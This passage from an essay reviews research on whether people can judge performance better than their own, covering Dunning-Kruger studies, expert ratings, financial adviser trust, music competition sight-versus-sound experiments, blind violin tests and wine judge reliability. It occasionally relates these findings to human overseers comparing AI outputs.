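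None of this affects the peer-grading result very much. The correlations of 0.66 and 0.37 are between the grades students gave and the true scores of the people they graded, so the graders' opinions of themselves don't enter the calculation. Random grades would have given both groups a correlation of about zero. If luck put some students in the wrong quarter, it probably made the two groups look more alike than they were. The small sample is a more serious concern.

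Another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments provides better evidence that a lack of knowledge causes the poor judgments. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then received about ten minutes of training in how to solve such puzzles, while the others did an unrelated task. When the students went back over their answers, trained students from the bottom quarter correctly identified 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for untrained students from the same quarter.

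The training made people better judges by teaching them to do the task. Ten minutes was enough because a single technique solved all the puzzles. An overseer judging a proof or a treatment plan would usually have much more to learn.

### Why a perfect test can look average

Dunning later examined more directly whether people recognize those who know more than they do. In *Q&A*, an interview with SmartPlanet, he describes giving people a logic test and then asking them to estimate other students' scores. They recognized poor performers, such as someone with 4 of 20 right. But when a student had all 20 right, their average estimate was only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for correct estimates did not help.

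Dunning and Cone call this problem the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. According to Dunning, people agree on who the worst performers are but not on who the best are. The interview gives no sample sizes, so its figures deserve less weight than those from the grammar experiment.

A simple calculation shows how the asymmetry could arise. Suppose a test has 20 questions with five options each, and a judge who gets 12 right grades other people's tests by comparing them with their own, so only a test with identical answers gets full marks. A perfect test matches the judge's answers only on the 12 questions the judge got right, so the judge gives it a 12. A student who guesses throughout gets about 4 right and also matches about 4 of the judge's answers, regardless of how much the judge knows. The judge therefore grades the guesser accurately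 but rates the perfect student as mediocre.

This judge never recognizes that someone is more skilled than they are, but can often tell which of two more skilled people is better. Each additional correct answer on a student's test raises the grade the judge gives by half a point on average. If one student has a perfect test and another has three errors in random places, the judge will prefer the perfect one almost nine times out of ten.

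The ranking can reverse if the errors are not random. Some wrong answers are tempting, so the student with three errors may have made the same mistakes as the judge. The judge then gives this student a 15 and the perfect student a 12. A judge is therefore most likely to choose the worse of two strong performances when the worse one contains wrong answers that the judge also believes.

Real judges seem to do somewhat better than this calculation implies. When the bottom students in the grammar study graded other people's tests, their errors averaged 3.5 questions. If they had only compared the answers with their own, they would have graded a typical test about six questions too low. They may have given credit for answers they were unsure about, or used what they knew about the group's scores.

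Dunning concludes from this research in *On Identifying Human Capital* that organizations have trouble recognizing their most expert members and that people within them fail to identify the best advice. The logic-test figures support only part of this. Someone who gives a perfect test a 12 and a weak one a 4 has underestimated the better student but still ranked the two correctly. The disagreement about who did best suggests that people also have trouble ranking the top students, but Dunning does not say how often they put a worse student first.

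### Knowing what one has missed

People usually don't know when they have overlooked something. Dunning describes an experiment with Boggle, a game in which players look for words in a grid of letters. After three puzzles, participants thought they had missed 18 words on average, but they had missed 154. Their estimates had no reliable relationship to the true number. When they saw the full list, they lowered their opinion of their own ability.

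In a related experiment that was closer to an overseer's work, psychology graduate students critiqued the methods of four studies in which researchers had planted flaws, and then rated their own critiques. Their ratings did not reflect how many flaws they had missed. Learning about the missed flaws led them to lower their ratings of their methodological skills, except for the skills they used in their own research.

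People can also be much better at noticing some kinds of error than others. In a study that Dunning cites, first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves. They identified 92% of the errors their instructors saw in glove use, but only 15% of those in swab handling. Testing them on glove use alone would have greatly overstated their ability to judge their own work.

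Confidence may be a poor guide to whose judgment to trust, because experts may not become less confident when they reach the limits of their knowledge. Yuhan Han and Dunning quizzed experts and non-experts on climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. According to the John Templeton Foundation's summary, experts were less overconfident overall, but only because more of their answers were right. When they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts.

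Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, and the same can be true of the public. Dunning cites a survey about American welfare policy in which the most confident respondents thought 25% of families received welfare, when the true figure was about 7%.

People seem less likely to give baseless opinions when they have an easy way to abstain. In another survey Dunning describes, researchers asked about laws that did not exist, such as a "monetary control act". About 36% of people gave an opinion, but only 11% to 14% did when the researchers explicitly offered the option of saying they didn't know. Letting overseers answer that they cannot tell which of two outputs is better might therefore reduce baseless verdicts.

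### Finding the most expert member of a group

Members of a group solving a problem together can question one another and watch one another work, which should make it easier to find out who knows most. *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups* cites studies by Libby, Trotman and Zimmer, by Littlepage and colleagues, and by others as evidence that groups perform better when they identify their more expert members and defer to them. The article also says that identifying these members is difficult because people cannot see expertise directly and have to rely on visible characteristics instead.

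Some of those characteristics have little to do with the task. In a meeting, people can hear how much a colleague talks and how confident the colleague sounds, but some people may talk a lot because they enjoy it. Bunderson (2014) calls the shortcuts people use "efficient but noisy", and argues that group members will look beyond these shortcuts only if they think doing so is worth the effort and feel able to do it.

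It may not be enough for only one member of a group to recognize the expert. Researchers writing on Social Science Space describe another experiment, in which they made one group member the expert by giving that person more information about a fictional company, and varied how many of the others knew this. They thought the group might start to treat the expert's contributions differently once a majority knew who the expert was. Such an experiment tests how groups use knowledge of who the expert is, but not whether they could have identified the expert themselves.

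Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts can predict who among them will be most accurate. They held six workshops with 123 participants from fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Each workshop included both relative novices and people with decades of experience, so many participants had related expertise but were judging people more senior than themselves. Participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about the workshop's topic, and finally answered five to ten such questions.

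The participants largely agreed about who would do well. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and the ratings they received from others ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even though some groups consisted mostly of strangers whose introductions lasted about a minute. People with more years of experience received higher ratings. But the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the workshops, either before or after the participants discussed the questions.

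Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the most accurate people is to test them. But the ratings may have been informative. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, and a handful of questions gives only a rough measure of each person's accuracy, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship between ratings and accuracy. The average of the six correlations, weighted by group size, is about 0.18 in favor of the higher-rated experts, both before and after discussion. By the earlier formula, the higher-rated of two experts would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time.

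These ratings had high reliability but low validity. The participants rated one another before seeing anyone answer a question, so the ratings also show how little a person's background reveals. Their ratings might have been more accurate if they had seen one another answer some questions first.

### Advisers who begin with easy questions

Watching someone answer questions can mislead people as well. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014) showed 1,274 Australians videos of actors playing two financial advisers. On each of four topics, one adviser gave correct advice and the other incorrect advice, and participants chose whose to follow. A correct choice earned an entry in a prize draw.

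Participants chose the correct advice 83% of the time. They did best on paying off debt, where more than 90% chose correctly, and had more trouble with fund fees and diversification. An earlier test of the materials suggested that people find it harder to reject bad advice than to recognize good advice. Almost half accepted the bad advice on fund fees, while about a third rejected the good advice.

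At the end, participants compared the two advisers. Some had seen an adviser who gave good advice on the two easy topics and bad advice on the two hard ones. They rated this adviser about as trustworthy and competent as other participants rated an adviser who was always right. An adviser who was wrong on the easy topics and right on the hard ones also gave two good and two bad recommendations, but participants trusted that adviser less than any other except one who was always wrong.

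It makes sense to judge advisers on the topics one understands, much as Goldman's novice does when checking an expert's track record, but the participants should have remained uncertain about the other topics. Agnew and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people interpret unclear advice according to what they already think of the adviser, then treat that interpretation as new evidence. A novice makes the same mistake by counting a disciple's opinion as independent support.

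In a later analysis, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with this way of updating. *First Impressions Matter*, the published version of the experiment, reports that participants more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad than those who gave bad advice first.

Credentials had a smaller effect. Displaying the title "Certified Financial Planner" raised the chance that participants would choose an adviser's recommendation by about five percentage points, whether or not the recommendation was correct. People may not be able to tell this genuine title from an invented one. When the researchers asked people to compare 11 credentials, the invented title "Master Financial Planner" came second.

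A success rate of 83% is encouraging, but the participants heard good and bad advice side by side on simple topics. Agnew and colleagues also cite a field study by Australia's financial regulator in which consumers met real advisers. More than 80% of the consumers said they trusted their adviser, although only 5% had received good advice according to an objective assessment. Trusting an adviser is different from judging the advice correct, but these consumers, unlike the participants, had no better recommendation to compare it with.

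### Larger gaps, feedback and discussion

Most of these experiments involved small differences in skill. The students graded people from the same university, and the financial topics were basic enough for many people to know the answers. A larger gap could make ranking harder. If the judge who compares every test with their own got 12 of the 20 questions right, each additional correct answer on a test raises its grade by half a point. If the judge got 8 right, it raises the grade by a quarter of a point, and if the judge was guessing, it doesn't raise the grade at all.

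However, large gaps in skill are obvious in some fields. Kruger and Dunning doubt that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan to a game of basketball. A golfer whose partner hits the ball 250 yards down the fairway can see whose shot was better. Kruger and Dunning also note that basketball coaches and art appraisers can be excellent judges of things they could never do themselves, because physical skill and knowledge of the field are separate. They expect the double burden mainly in areas such as grammar and logic, where knowing what is right is most of the skill.

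People also tend to recognize their limits when they have no idea where to start. Few would volunteer to perform heart surgery, but many football fans think they could manage their team better than its manager. Dunning argues that people overestimate themselves only when they know enough to put together a plausible answer. An AI system that explains its work in plain language might make non-experts feel they know enough to answer questions on which they would otherwise have deferred to someone else.

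The grammar graders never learned the tests' true scores, so they couldn't correct their mistakes. Feedback might have helped, but it doesn't always make people's self-assessments accurate. Patrick Heck and colleagues studied tournament chess players, who know their official ratings and what the ratings mean. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the results may be the strongest evidence yet for the Dunning–Kruger effect. But the players were assessing themselves, and a player who expects to improve may still know which opponents are stronger.

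Most of the judges also worked alone and quickly. In Burgman and colleagues' six workshops, most participants could discuss the questions and challenge one another's reasoning before giving a final answer, and average accuracy improved in every workshop. In all but one, the average of the group's final answers was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, the initial answers of its most highly rated member. A group that cannot tell who its best member is may therefore lose little accuracy by discussing the question and averaging everyone's answers.

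## Music experiments in which listeners pick the competition winner

Music competitions resemble the situation of an overseer who has to rank two performances that they couldn't match. Few people who listen to the finalists of an international piano competition could play a single phrase as well, and even a professional musician will often be judging someone better. In the grammar and logic experiments, by contrast, most of the judges could have answered at least some of the questions themselves. Because a jury has already named the competition winner, researchers can compare listeners' choices with the jury's.

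The best-known experiments are Chia-Jung Tsay's, published in 2013 as *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance*. Tsay concluded that people "actually depend primarily on visual information" when they judge music. Other researchers have since reproduced the main result with some recordings and found the opposite with others.

### Six-second clips of three finalists

Tsay took recordings of the top three finalists in each of ten international competitions, mostly for piano, and cut a six-second clip of each player. For each trio, participants picked the player they thought had won. According to Vogt and colleagues' summary of the experiments, a choice counted as correct if it matched the jury's, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

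In a separate experiment, Tsay asked people which kind of recording they would want if they could win money for naming the winner. According to the extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Silent line videos pick music contest winners*, 58.5% chose sound alone, 14.2% chose silent video, and 27.4% chose video with sound, even though that option reduced their prize.

Participants with little or no experience of classical music (106 people) picked the winner 52.5% of the time from silent video and 25.5% of the time from sound. Tsay then tested 185 similar people, each of whom got only one kind of recording. They were right 46.4% of the time with silent video, 28.8% with sound alone and 35.4% with both, so adding sound to the video made people less accurate.

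Professional musicians did no better. The 103 tested picked the winner 47.0% of the time from silent video, 25.7% from sound and 29.5% from both, although 82.3% had said sound was the most important information. According to The Strad, some of Tsay's professionals had experience judging competitions. The experts who watched silent video had very little confidence in their choices and did not know that they were outperforming colleagues who could hear the music.

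To find out what people were responding to, Tsay reduced the videos to moving outlines, which hid the players' faces and clothes. The 89 people who watched these still picked the winner 48.8% of the time. Other participants chose the player in each trio who best fitted a particular adjective. When they watched silent video and chose the most passionate player, their choice was the winner 59.6% of the time, a higher rate than in any of the tests above, where people named the winner directly. When they chose the most confident player, their choice was the winner only 37.4% of the time.

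Guessing would pick the winner a third of the time, but one group of 35 professionals who heard six seconds of sound was right only 20.5% of the time. They must have tended to prefer the sound of players who lost. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post suggests that each listener favors a particular style of playing, while a jury averages out such tastes. This could explain a score near chance, but not one well below it.

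Luck in the choice of clips is a more plausible explanation. Suppose all listeners have the same taste, and it is unrelated to who won. With ten trios, the group's score would still vary around 33% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, depending on which clips the researcher used. Recruiting more listeners would not reduce this variation, because they would all make the same choices. Real listeners disagree, so the variation is smaller, but a result from ten trios always depends partly on which trios were used.

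### The same test with other clips

In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) tested how much Tsay's results depended on the clips. Their first experiment repeated Tsay's with 375 people and nine of the original ten trios. The second, with 300 people, used new six-second clips and showed only the winner and the runner-up. In the third, 150 people compared winners with players whom Mehr and colleagues describe as eliminated in earlier rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, next to Tsay's figures for people without musical training.

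| Experiment | Players compared | Guessing | Sound | Silent video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay | Three finalists | 33.3% | 28.8% | 46.4% | 35.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, first | Three finalists, mostly the same clips | 33.3% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, second | Winner and runner-up, new clips | 50% | 44.6% | 51.1% | 42.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, third | Winner and a lower-placed player | 50% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |

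The first experiment confirmed Tsay's result, though the advantage of silent video over guessing shrank from 13 points to 5. Mehr and colleagues also tested these participants' musical hearing by asking them whether two short melodies or rhythms were the same. Scores on this test did not predict how often participants picked the winner from any kind of recording.

In the second experiment, people who watched silent video did no better than chance. One possible reason is that they chose between two finalists instead of three. Mehr and colleagues point out that a viewer who can always rule out the weakest of three finalists, but cannot tell the other two apart, will be right 50% of the time, which is close to most of Tsay's scores for silent video. The same viewer would also score 50% when shown only the winner and the runner-up, but with two finalists, guessing would give the same score.

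Viewers in the first experiment scored 38.7% with three options, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.18. The same d′ would produce about 55% with two options, but Mehr and colleagues measured 51.1%, with a margin of error of a little over three points. So the original viewers' small advantage seems not to have carried over fully to the new clips, unless it came mainly from ruling out the weakest player. Mehr and colleagues changed the clips and the number of players at the same time, so they cannot say which change mattered.

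Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, dispute that the second experiment was a failure. They reanalyzed the data and found that people did significantly better with silent video than with sound, as Tsay had reported. Both descriptions are accurate, but silent video beat sound only because the people who listened did worse than chance. Whether viewers can recognize the better player depends on how they compare with chance, and their 51.1% accuracy does not show that they can.

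Tsay extended the work to ensembles in 2014, and non-experts again picked the winners from silent video, doing so 46.4% of the time in one experiment. Wilbiks and Yi (2022), in *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, showed the same silent clips to 96 people with little or no training, who picked the winners 35.0% of the time. Different material therefore cannot explain the failure to replicate Tsay's result.

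Mehr and colleagues also question which visual cues the successful viewers were using. The original videos differ in whether the camera moves and whether it shows the player's hands, and some players wear much more revealing clothes than others. A researcher who picks six seconds from a long performance may also unintentionally pick a visually striking moment. The moving outlines remove some of these differences, but they are made from the same footage and keep its camera movements and choice of moments.

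### How far apart the players are

The third experiment reversed Tsay's result. When winners were compared with lower-placed players, people picked the winner most often with sound alone and did no better than chance with silent video. Mehr and colleagues think the difference in playing between these performers was large enough to hear. This fits Tsay's explanation of the original result. According to the Harvard Gazette (2013), Tsay believes that musical differences between top performers are often slight, which leaves room for visual cues to decide the outcome.

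A simple model shows how this could happen without anyone changing how they judge. Suppose a jury's score for each player is 0.8 times musical quality plus 0.6 times visual appeal, and that the two are unrelated and vary equally among all entrants. Someone who ranked the players perfectly by musical quality would agree with the jury on about 80% of pairs, and someone who ranked them perfectly by visual appeal would agree on about 70%.

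Now suppose only the best musicians reach the final, so musical quality varies a quarter as much as before, while visual appeal varies just as much. The perfect judge of music now agrees with the jury on only 60% of pairs, and the perfect judge of visual appeal on 90%. In reality, the earlier rounds would also narrow the range of visual appeal if juries respond to it, so the shift would be smaller, but it would go in the same direction whenever selection has mostly been for musical quality. An overseer comparing two AI outputs that have both passed strict accuracy checks may be in a similar position, with style accounting for most of the remaining difference.

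Chiba and colleagues tested the idea directly and fixed their predictions before collecting data. They showed 155 Japanese participants pairs of pianists and pairs of players of the Tsugaru shamisen, a three-stringed folk instrument. Each pair included a first-place player and either the second-place player or a lower-ranked one. As predicted, the advantage shifted from sight towards sound when the gap in rank was larger, for both instruments.

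However, the results differed by instrument. When the performers were closely ranked, participants picked the winner more accurately from silent video than from sound for pianists, but not for shamisen players. When the performers were far apart in rank, participants did better with sound than with silent video for shamisen players, but not for pianists, even though Chiba and colleagues used the same piano clips with which Mehr and colleagues had found a large advantage for sound.

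Chiba and colleagues suggest that the gap between those pianists was not very wide, since three of the five supposedly weaker players had finished third or reached the semi-final. The weaker shamisen players had finished eighth at best, and some had placed between 21st and 50th. But a narrow gap between the pianists doesn't explain why American students could hear the difference and Japanese participants could not.

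An earlier version of the experiment, reported in Scannell's undergraduate thesis *Sound Judgment* (2014), also raises doubts about the gap. It used pairs of pianists from the same five competitions as the third experiment of Mehr and colleagues. People who heard six seconds of sound did better than chance overall, but when Scannell tested each pair separately, only two of the five showed a clear effect. The stronger effect was for the pair from the 2007 Franz Liszt competition. Chiba and colleagues list that pair's loser as the third-place finisher, so if Scannell used the same two players, listeners did best on a pair that was close in rank.

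Rank may be a poor measure of how different two players sound in a given six seconds. In an experiment in Tsay's 2014 work, 172 people compared orchestras from a top-ten list with regional or university orchestras. The gap between these orchestras should be far wider than the gap between competition finalists, but listeners chose the top orchestra only 53.0% of the time from sound, not reliably better than guessing. They were right 64.3% of the time from silent video and 60.6% from video with sound. The video may have revealed things other than the playing, since a famous orchestra might perform in a grander hall and be filmed with better cameras. Mehr and colleagues similarly object that nobody controlled what else was in the picture in these videos.

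Longer clips have not helped listeners much. Scannell also tried 60-second clips with 112 students, who did no better than chance whether they were given sound, video or both. Tsay reports that with recordings of up to 60 seconds, people who could hear the music performed at chance. Jurors hear each finalist for far longer, often over several rounds, so these experiments don't show how well an untrained listener would do after a whole recital.

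Performances also look different across traditions. Chiba and colleagues note that the pianists wore formal clothes and moved a lot, while cameras panned and zoomed around them. The shamisen players moved less, some wore jeans, and the camera stayed still. Blind musicians developed the Tsugaru style, which may be one reason showmanship counts for less in it. If so, viewers of the shamisen videos had few visual cues for choosing between closely matched players.

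Surface cues can mislead listeners as well as viewers. In one shamisen pair, people who watched silent video picked the winner more often than people who listened. Chiba and colleagues suspect that the lower-ranked player's instrument, with its hard body and tightly stretched skin, made a striking sound that non-experts preferred to the winner's subtler playing. In a piano pair, people who watched did worse than chance, perhaps because the winner made unusual facial expressions while the runner-up looked composed.

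### Matched performances and trained ears

Two later studies removed some of the differences that Mehr and colleagues had objected to. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) tested how musical experience affects such judgments by asking 301 people to judge Japanese high school brass bands. Each trio of clips showed three bands playing the same part of the same piece, filmed from camera angles as similar as possible. All the bands had won gold awards at regional competitions, but only one in each trio had qualified for the national final.

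The 171 participants who had played in brass bands picked the qualifier 39.4% of the time from sound. This was slightly better than chance and would correspond to about 56% in a test with two options. They did no better with silent video, at 37.1%. Musicians with no brass band experience did better with silent video (49.5%) than with sound (29.4%).

These other musicians are adjacent experts, with an average of almost 12 years of training, mostly on keyboard and string instruments. From sound alone, they did no better than people with no training, who scored 35.7%. Samma and colleagues similarly point out that Tsay's professionals were orchestral musicians who mostly judged pianists. An expert's ear for quality may be specific to an instrument or a genre. If so, those experiments underestimated how well experts in the relevant instrument or genre can judge from sound.

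Samma and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that people without musical training do not favor sight over sound. Only 18 untrained people watched the silent videos, and they picked the qualifier 43.2% of the time, close to the rate for Tsay's untrained viewers. With so few people, the result missed the strict significance threshold that Samma and colleagues had set.

Vogt and colleagues applied similar controls to solo violinists. Their 104 participants compared three semi-finalists playing the same passage, filmed in similar ways, in clips of 16 to 25 seconds that each contained a complete musical phrase. Participants picked the eventual winner 50.5% of the time from silent video, 35.1% from sound alone, and 38.0% from video with sound. Neither of the last two was reliably better than guessing. Different pieces and camera angles therefore can't fully explain Tsay's findings.

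In this study, participants who reported good listening skills for their level of musical experience picked more winners by sound than other participants did, and professional violinists and violists picked more than people who had never played either instrument. Neither advantage appeared when participants could see the players. This fits the brass band result, but only six professionals took part, and each judged two trios by sound, for twelve choices in all.

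The experiment also used only four competitions. By the earlier calculation, if all viewers shared a taste unrelated to winning, their score on four trios would have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Better matching makes each comparison fairer, but suitable recordings are hard to find, so Vogt and colleagues had fewer comparisons.

### A jury that could see the players

All the competition experiments measure agreement with a jury, whose members may have responded to what they saw as well as what they heard. A viewer who picks the winner from silent video might therefore recognize good playing by sight, or might like the same gestures as the jury.

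In WGBH's *How to win that music competition* (2013), Tsay says that the original judges "heavily overweighted visual information at the expense of sound". But Tsay also denies that this makes their judgments superficial, because movement conveys passion, involvement and creativity, which are part of a good performance. The second claim weakens the first, because the more the players' movements reveal about the quality of a performance, the more reason the jurors had to pay attention to them.

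Visual cues could also have predicted the verdict without influencing it. The Overcoming Bias commenter who brought up listeners' individual tastes compares the experiments to guessing the winner of a chess match from the opening. In a game between top players, an observer may learn nothing from the first ten moves but a little from the players' faces about who expects to win, even though their expressions don't decide the game. Likewise, a pianist who is playing unusually well might also move more freely, and jurors with their eyes closed might have chosen the same winner.

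The model of the jury shows how much it matters which explanation is right. In the final, the perfect judge of visual appeal agreed with the jury on 90% of pairs, but would have picked the better musician only 50% of the time, because visual appeal was unrelated to musical quality in that example. In an experiment scored against the jury's choices, this person would seem very good at recognizing talent.

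The participants seem to have thought they were judging quality, rather than guessing what would impress a jury. Vogt and colleagues asked them to rate each performance as well as name the winner, and in the silent condition the player they named had their highest rating, or tied for it, 93% of the time. These ratings could be sincere and still reflect a shared bias.

Correct picks are easier to interpret when listeners only hear the music. The player's gestures can't influence them, so if they agree with the jury, both are presumably responding to something in the playing. The 68.4% score that Mehr and colleagues measured from sound alone is therefore better evidence that people can recognize good music than any of the scores from silent video, even though it comes from just five pairs of pianists. It also suggests that the juries did respond to sound, at least when the players differed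 enough in quality.

Blind auditions offer some independent evidence about juries. Wilbiks and Yi cite a study of American orchestras in which Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse estimated that hiding candidates behind a screen raised the proportion of women among new hires by 30%. If that is right, seeing the candidates had been affecting decisions for reasons unrelated to the music. Chiba and colleagues note, however, that the effect of blind auditions on bias is still controversial.

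Even a jury free of visual bias would be an imperfect standard. Tsay puts the average agreement between expert judges at 67%, and The Incidental Economist's *How we judge musical performances* quotes passages describing a relative lack of consensus among them about who should win. When jurors disagree this much, a different panel might have chosen another finalist, so a listener who prefers the runner-up may not be wrong.

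Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having a panel of experts rank the complete performances from sound alone and checking whether silent viewers can predict that ranking. If the viewers could, the players' movements would have to carry some information about the music. None of the competition experiments included such a panel, so they support a narrower claim than Tsay's. The Conversation calls the general conclusion misleading and argues that people may judge music by its sound most of the time but rely on looks when the choice is hard.

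### Famous names and old violins

Even when listeners can't see the performers, they often know something about who is playing, and this can influence their judgment. Kroger and Margulis (2017) played pairs of piano recordings to people without musical training and told them that one pianist was a world-famous professional and the other a conservatory student. Some of these labels were false. Listeners tended to favor whichever recording was labeled as the professional's. Such labels are useful when they are true, but listeners who rely on them can be misled by false ones.

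In a blind test, violinists can judge instruments without knowing their reputations. Many musicians believe that violins by old Italian makers such as Antonio Stradivari sound better than modern ones. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2012), in *Player preferences among new and old violins*, asked 21 experienced violinists to try three old Italian violins and three new ones. The players wore dark goggles in a dimly lit hotel room, and a dab of scent on each instrument masked the smell of old wood. Only eight chose an old violin as the one they would most like to take home. The most popular instrument was new, and the least popular was a Stradivari.

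Critics objected that the first test took place in a hotel room rather than a concert hall and that leading soloists might be more discerning. Fritz and colleagues addressed both points in a second test, published in 2014, in which ten well-known soloists played twelve violins in a rehearsal room and a concert hall. Six chose a new violin as a possible replacement for their own, and the soloists as a group could not tell old violins from new ones. In tests the researchers reported in 2017, audiences in two halls generally preferred the new violins, thought their sound carried better, and could not reliably say which violins were old.

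A violin's age is a matter of record, so the players' and listeners' failure to identify the old violins doesn't depend on any jury's taste. No such record exists for a violin's quality. Fritz and colleagues measured preferences, and a violinist might come to value an instrument only after months of playing it. The tests also covered few violins, so other old instruments might have done better. But the soloists had spent their careers listening to violins, and many would have expected to recognize a Stradivari within minutes.

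## Wine tastings with hidden labels and repeated samples

The music experiments scored listeners against a jury, but none tested whether the jury would pick the same winner again. This is easy to test with wine, because an organizer can pour the same wine several times without telling the judges. Competition judges are mostly experienced, and some make wine themselves, so their results also show how consistently people judge a field they know well.

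### The same wine three times

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who taught oceanography and statistics, owns a small winery in northern California. He began studying wine competitions after his own wines won at some and got nothing at others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested wine judges at the California State Fair over four years. Each panel of four experts received a series of 30 wines, and hidden among them were three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. About 10% of them kept their scores for the repeated wine within one medal group, while another 10% sometimes gave it scores ranging from bronze to gold.

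The test measures a judge's reliability, and nobody has to know how good the wine is to run it. But a judge who can't tell wines apart could still pass by giving every wine a silver medal, since those ratings would be perfectly consistent.

Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance on every panel. This method divides the variation in scores into parts due to the wine, other factors such as the judge, and random error. The awards depended on the wine alone in only about half of the panels. Some of the other panels may still have ranked the wines consistently, because a judge who is stricter about every wine creates a judge effect without changing the order of the wines. The panels whose awards depended only on the wine may not have recognized quality, since their scores could have followed another property of the wine, such as sweetness.

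*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (Hodgson and Cao, 2014) describes an exam that judges pass by giving similar scores to identical wines. The exam accounts for how likely a judge is to pass by luck. When Hodgson and Cao applied it to the results of a major competition, few judges passed, and many of those who failed had worked in the wine industry for a long time.

A later analysis of four tastings with hidden repeats was more favorable to the judges. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017) found that they rated the repeats more alike than chance would predict. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two thirds within two ranks. Bodington proposes treating a rating as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed fact about the wine.

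The International Organization of Vine and Wine sets the thresholds for bronze, silver and gold medals at 80, 85 and 90 points. Suppose a judge's scores for one wine average 87, with a standard deviation of 3. The judge will give it a gold about 16% of the time. A better wine that averages 89, with the same standard deviation, will get a gold about 37% of the time, and the judge will score it below the first wine in about a third of comparisons.

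Some of the variation has known causes. In *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, Bodington (2023) reviews evidence going back to the 1950s, including Ashton's 2012 article on the reliability and consensus of experienced judges, and concludes that ratings are uncertain but not merely random. Scores bunch just below the medal thresholds, which suggests that judges sometimes choose the medal before the number. Tasting order also affects ratings. In one experiment, knowledgeable tasters were more prone than novices to favor wines because they came first or last. Some judges also report being tempted to overrate a dry, acidic wine after several sweet ones because it is refreshing.

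A judge who gives the same wine two different scores may therefore be accurately reporting two different experiences. But for anyone who uses the scores, the effect is the same as a mistake, because the wine hasn't changed.

### Gold medals in thirteen competitions

If individual judges are this variable, different competitions should often disagree. Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, collected results for more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold, but 84% of those gold winners also received no award in at least one other competition.

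That second figure, 84%, partly reflects how many competitions each wine entered. Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times that among wines that entered five competitions and won at least one gold, about 75% got nothing in at least one of the others. If the results were independent, a 29% chance of getting nothing at each of the other four competitions would be enough to produce this figure. So gold winners usually won something elsewhere, but the 84% doesn't show whether they did so more often than ordinary entries.

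According to an article quoted in *Fun With Statistics*, each wine seemed to have about a 9% chance of a gold in any competition. Hodgson took wines that had entered the same number of competitions, such as five, and counted how many had won no golds, one gold and so on. The graph nearly matched the one for five flips of a coin that lands on heads 9% of the time. The 47% figure is also compatible with luck, since a wine with a 9% chance each time would have a 48% chance of at least one gold in seven competitions.

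However, a graph that looks like chance doesn't prove that all the wines were equally likely to win gold. The table compares three imaginary groups of wines that enter five competitions. In every group, the average chance of a gold is 9%.

| Golds in five competitions | Every wine has a 9% chance | A fifth of wines have 17%, the rest 7% | A fifth of wines have 25%, the rest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
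| None | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| One | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| Two or more | 7% | 7% | 9% |

In the middle column, the best wines are more than twice as likely to win gold as the others, but the results are hard to tell apart from pure luck. If the best wines were five times as likely to win, the difference would be visible. Hodgson's graph is therefore evidence against large differences in the wines' chances, but not against modest ones.

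Competition organizers disliked the study, and the chairman of the Los Angeles County Fair's contest called the idea that everything is chance "hogwash". Joe Roberts, a wine educator, objected that Hodgson had pooled competitions with very different procedures and judges, which would make a meaningful gold from a well-run contest look random. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't help a buyer who cannot tell which contests are well run. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, was not surprised by the results and attributed them to judges' lack of training in sensory perception.

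VoxEU's *Ranking wines using the Shapley value* suggests that the problem may lie in the rating method instead of the judges, which could be part of the explanation. Competitions ask judges to grade each wine on an absolute scale, and a judge might be able to tell which of two wines is better even if they would score each one differently the second time. Hodgson's studies don't include such comparisons, so they show more about grading than about ranking.

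### Disagreement and differences in taste

Within one competition, judges agree more than Hodgson's study of gold medals might suggest. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) analyzed the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines. For each judge, Bodington calculated a multiple correlation, which measures how well the other judges' combined ratings predict that judge's own. Most of the correlations were strong and positive, but Bodington could not distinguish about 10% of the judges' ratings from random numbers.

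In data from the 2019 California State Fair, the correlations between pairs of judges were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. By the formula for random pairs given earlier, two judges correlated this strongly would agree on which of two wines is better about 60% to 75% of the time.

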